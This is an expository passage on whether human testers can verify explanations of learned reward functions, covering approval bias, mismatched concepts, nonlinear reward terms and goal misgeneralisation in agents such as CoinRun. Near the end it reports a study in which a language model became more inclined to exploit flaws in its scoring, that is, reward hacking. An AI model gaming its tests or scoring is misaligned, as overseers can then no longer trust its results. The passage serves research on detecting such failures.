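People can misjudge even a complete and faithful explanation. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules appeared as logical formulas, English text or decision trees. For each rule, participants decided whether every plan that obeyed it would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey it. They were right 45% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. The format made no significant difference. People who knew formal logic did better but tended to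 be overconfident.

Participants were also biased towards approval. They usually approved valid rules, but they also usually approved invalid rules that allowed a loss. In reward learning, a mistaken rejection leads to another round of feedback, but a mistaken approval can end the process with the wrong reward.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people on a language model's answers to science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. The approval rates below follow from the accuracy figures in the paper:

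| Shown with the answer | Approved right answers | Approved wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

A one-sided argument made people more likely to approve both right and wrong answers. Arguments on both sides raised approval of right answers and lowered approval of wrong ones. Each group of 25 people made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers in total, so differences of 5 or 6 points could be due to chance. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people switched to an AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong.

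With error rates like these, one approval is weak evidence. Suppose a learned reward has a 50% chance of being right, and testers approve 75% of right explanations and 58% of wrong ones. One approval raises the chance to only 56%. Reaching 95% would take 12 approvals in a row if the testers' errors were independent, but someone who misunderstands the weight for dogs once will probably misunderstand it again.

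*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model's reasoning depended mostly on whether they agreed with its conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. Omissions were the hardest errors to detect. The car that learned R1 presents both problems because it correctly stops for an owner with dogs, but R1 omits dogs.

None of these participants judged explanations of a reward, and deciding whether a car's reward should account for dogs is easier than checking a physics answer. Ranking should also reduce the bias towards approval, because a tester who has to choose between two explanations cannot approve both. But if neither explanation mentions dogs, the tester may still overlook them. Long lists and formulas depend heavily on the tester's judgement because they are hard to check. Feature subsets, abstractions and short statements depend on it because the tester has to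 think of what is missing, whereas a gradient explanation at least shows that the gradient for dogs is zero.

### Do the person and the agent mean the same thing?

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how a difference in concepts can lead to a wrong reward. Its grids contain blocks that look solid, but some squares in them, called notches, let a person through, like unlocked doors in a building. Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. In one of three grids she can reach the bakery by an open path, but in the other two she would have to use a notch. Because she doesn't know about notches, she goes to the bakery once and the restaurant twice.

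A standard learner assumes that Alice understands the whole map, so it concludes with confidence that she prefers the restaurant. Rane and colleagues instead infer her reward R together with T̃, her own understanding of how she can move around the map:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

where ζ is the route she takes. This model correctly inferred that Alice prefers the bakery, since a preference for the bakery and ignorance of notches together account for all three routes. The researchers also showed the routes to 100 people, whose judgements were much closer to this model's than to the standard learner's.

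An explanation would expose this mistake, because Alice would reject a reward function that favours the restaurant. But it may not help when the person and the agent use the same name for different features, because the person can approve a suitable weight without noticing that the feature is wrong. Suppose the agent displays a penalty for "walking into a building". Alice approves, thinking of walls, but the agent's feature includes unlocked doors. Similarly, a weight of −10 for "dog" looks right, but if the car's detector was trained on pictures of dogs on leads, it may not respond to a stray.

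Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, propose a measure of how well a robot's features, φ_R, match the aspects of a situation that matter to the person, φ_H:

ψ = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ dim(φ_R)

The sum covers all situations, and F is the linear transformation that brings the robot's features closest to the person's. The last term penalises the number of features, because irrelevant ones can lead to spurious correlations. λ sets the size of this penalty.

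If a coffee-carrying robot's features cover only its efficiency and the angle of the mug, no set of weights on those features can express the owner's wish to keep the coffee away from a laptop. The owner could approve the best weights available and still see the robot carry the mug over the keyboard. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that REVEALE, in its linear form, implicitly assumes that some set of weights can represent the intended reward.

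What people call important may also differ from what they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the stated priorities of 1,396 people with their ratings of 29,347 chatbot responses. People who prioritised an attribute, such as creativity, favoured responses from models that other participants considered strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on a text measure designed to capture it. Features the survey had not asked about, such as length, formatting and refusals, were at least as closely related to the ratings as those text measures. A person could therefore approve a high weight on "creativity" when the measure with that label captures something they do not reward.

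More concrete statements were more informative. For example, people who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave less weight to length in their ratings. This is consistent with Wojtowicz and colleagues' finding that people can improve a preference model by editing specific statements about their choices.

Named concepts, abstractions and explanations in words depend most on shared meanings. Demonstrations need no shared vocabulary, but the viewer still has to notice what the agent is responding to in the scene.

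### Does approval at some states cover the others?

If a reward is linear, a tester who correctly approves its gradient at one state has also approved the score of every state, including unseen ones.

One additional term can break this guarantee. Let p be 1 when a pedestrian is ahead and d be 1 when a dog is ahead, and 0 otherwise. Suppose people want driving on to cost 10 points for each:

R*(p, d) = −10p − 10d

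The car has instead learned

R(p, d) = −10p − 10d + 40·max(0, d − p − 0.5)

The extra term is a single unit of an ordinary neural network. It is zero unless a dog is present without a pedestrian.

| Situation | Intended score for driving on | Learned score | Intended gradient (pedestrian, dog) | Learned gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0 | 0 | (−10, −10) | (−10, −10) |
| Lone pedestrian | −10 | −10 | (−10, −10) | (−10, −10) |
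| Owner with a dog | −20 | −20 | (−10, −10) | (−10, −10) |
| Lone dog | −10 | +10 | (−10, −10) | (−50, +30) |

A tester who checks every situation except the one with a lone dog will find the scores and gradients exactly right, even though the car still earns 10 points for driving on there. Saliency maps would pass the same tests.

LIME could reveal the error because it samples other cases around the tested one. If it weights all four situations equally, its linear model has coefficients of −20 for pedestrians and 0 for dogs. These coefficients differ from the gradient in every situation, but the zero would alert the tester. A counterfactual that removes the owner would show the error directly. Both methods reveal the error only if they generate a case with a dog alone.

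Testing more states does not restore the guarantee, because a network could contain a similar term for any untested combination, and 20 features that are each present or absent have more than a million combinations. Random testing can provide a statistical guarantee. If the explanation is wrong in a fraction f of situations, n random tests miss every error with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. After 299 tests without an error, a careful tester can be 95% confident that f is below 1%. For the same confidence that f is below 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 tests without an error. The tests also have to come from the situations the agent will meet, and the car's recordings did not include all of these.

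In practice, few networks are likely to have errors that fall only between the tests. The reward in REVEALE's road navigation task was a neural network, and exact gradient feedback still closed most of the gap to the true reward. Approval can therefore extend well to untested cases, even without a guarantee. Local explanations, such as attributions, counterfactuals and concept weights that change with the prompt, rely on this most. A global statement about a nonlinear reward avoids the problem only if it is faithful, which is hard to establish without checking many individual cases.

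### Does the behaviour follow the reward?

Even if the reward function is right, training may produce a policy that pursues something else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned points for visiting coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order. The agent kept following the bot and losing points, even though its observations included the losses. The reward function was correct throughout, but in training, following the bot had earned the same points as pursuing the right order.

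Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. A faithful explanation of this reward would be "coin: +10", which any tester would approve.

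The agent also had a critic, a second network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The reward was for the coin, but the critic gave its highest values near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases, so the policy did not match the critic either. An explanation based on the critic's estimates would therefore have described neither the reward nor the behaviour. This is a risk for reward bars and HIGHLIGHTS summaries when an agent acts through a separate policy network.

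Language models can develop a similar gap. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al.) reports that training on perfectly labelled outcomes can still make a model more inclined to exploit flaws in its scoring. In the training data, half of the written reasoning mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. The model could learn from this reasoning even though the labels were right.

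More varied training reduces the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare cases have little influence under standard training. If each level's return lies between 0 and 1, and ignoring the coin lowers the return in 1% of levels, the average return falls by at most 0.01. Training may stop before it corrects such a small shortfall.

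One proposal is to train the policy against an adversary that selects the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that ignores the coin would then keep meeting levels where doing so lowers its return. A policy within a margin ε of the best result against this adversary is provably also within ε of the optimum on any mixture of the available levels. Current methods only approximate this training and sometimes still produce the wrong goal. The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, so people would still need to check the reward itself.

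Weights, attributions, counterfactuals and statements about the reward all depend on this premise, because none of them describes the policy. Clips of the trained policy don't depend on it, but they show the policy's behavior only in the scenes they include. The premise is more likely to hold for an agent that plans each action directly from its reward function than for one that runs a trained policy, although planning can still go wrong. A tester who has approved every weight in the car's reward should therefore still check in a simulator how the car's trained policy responds to a lone dog.
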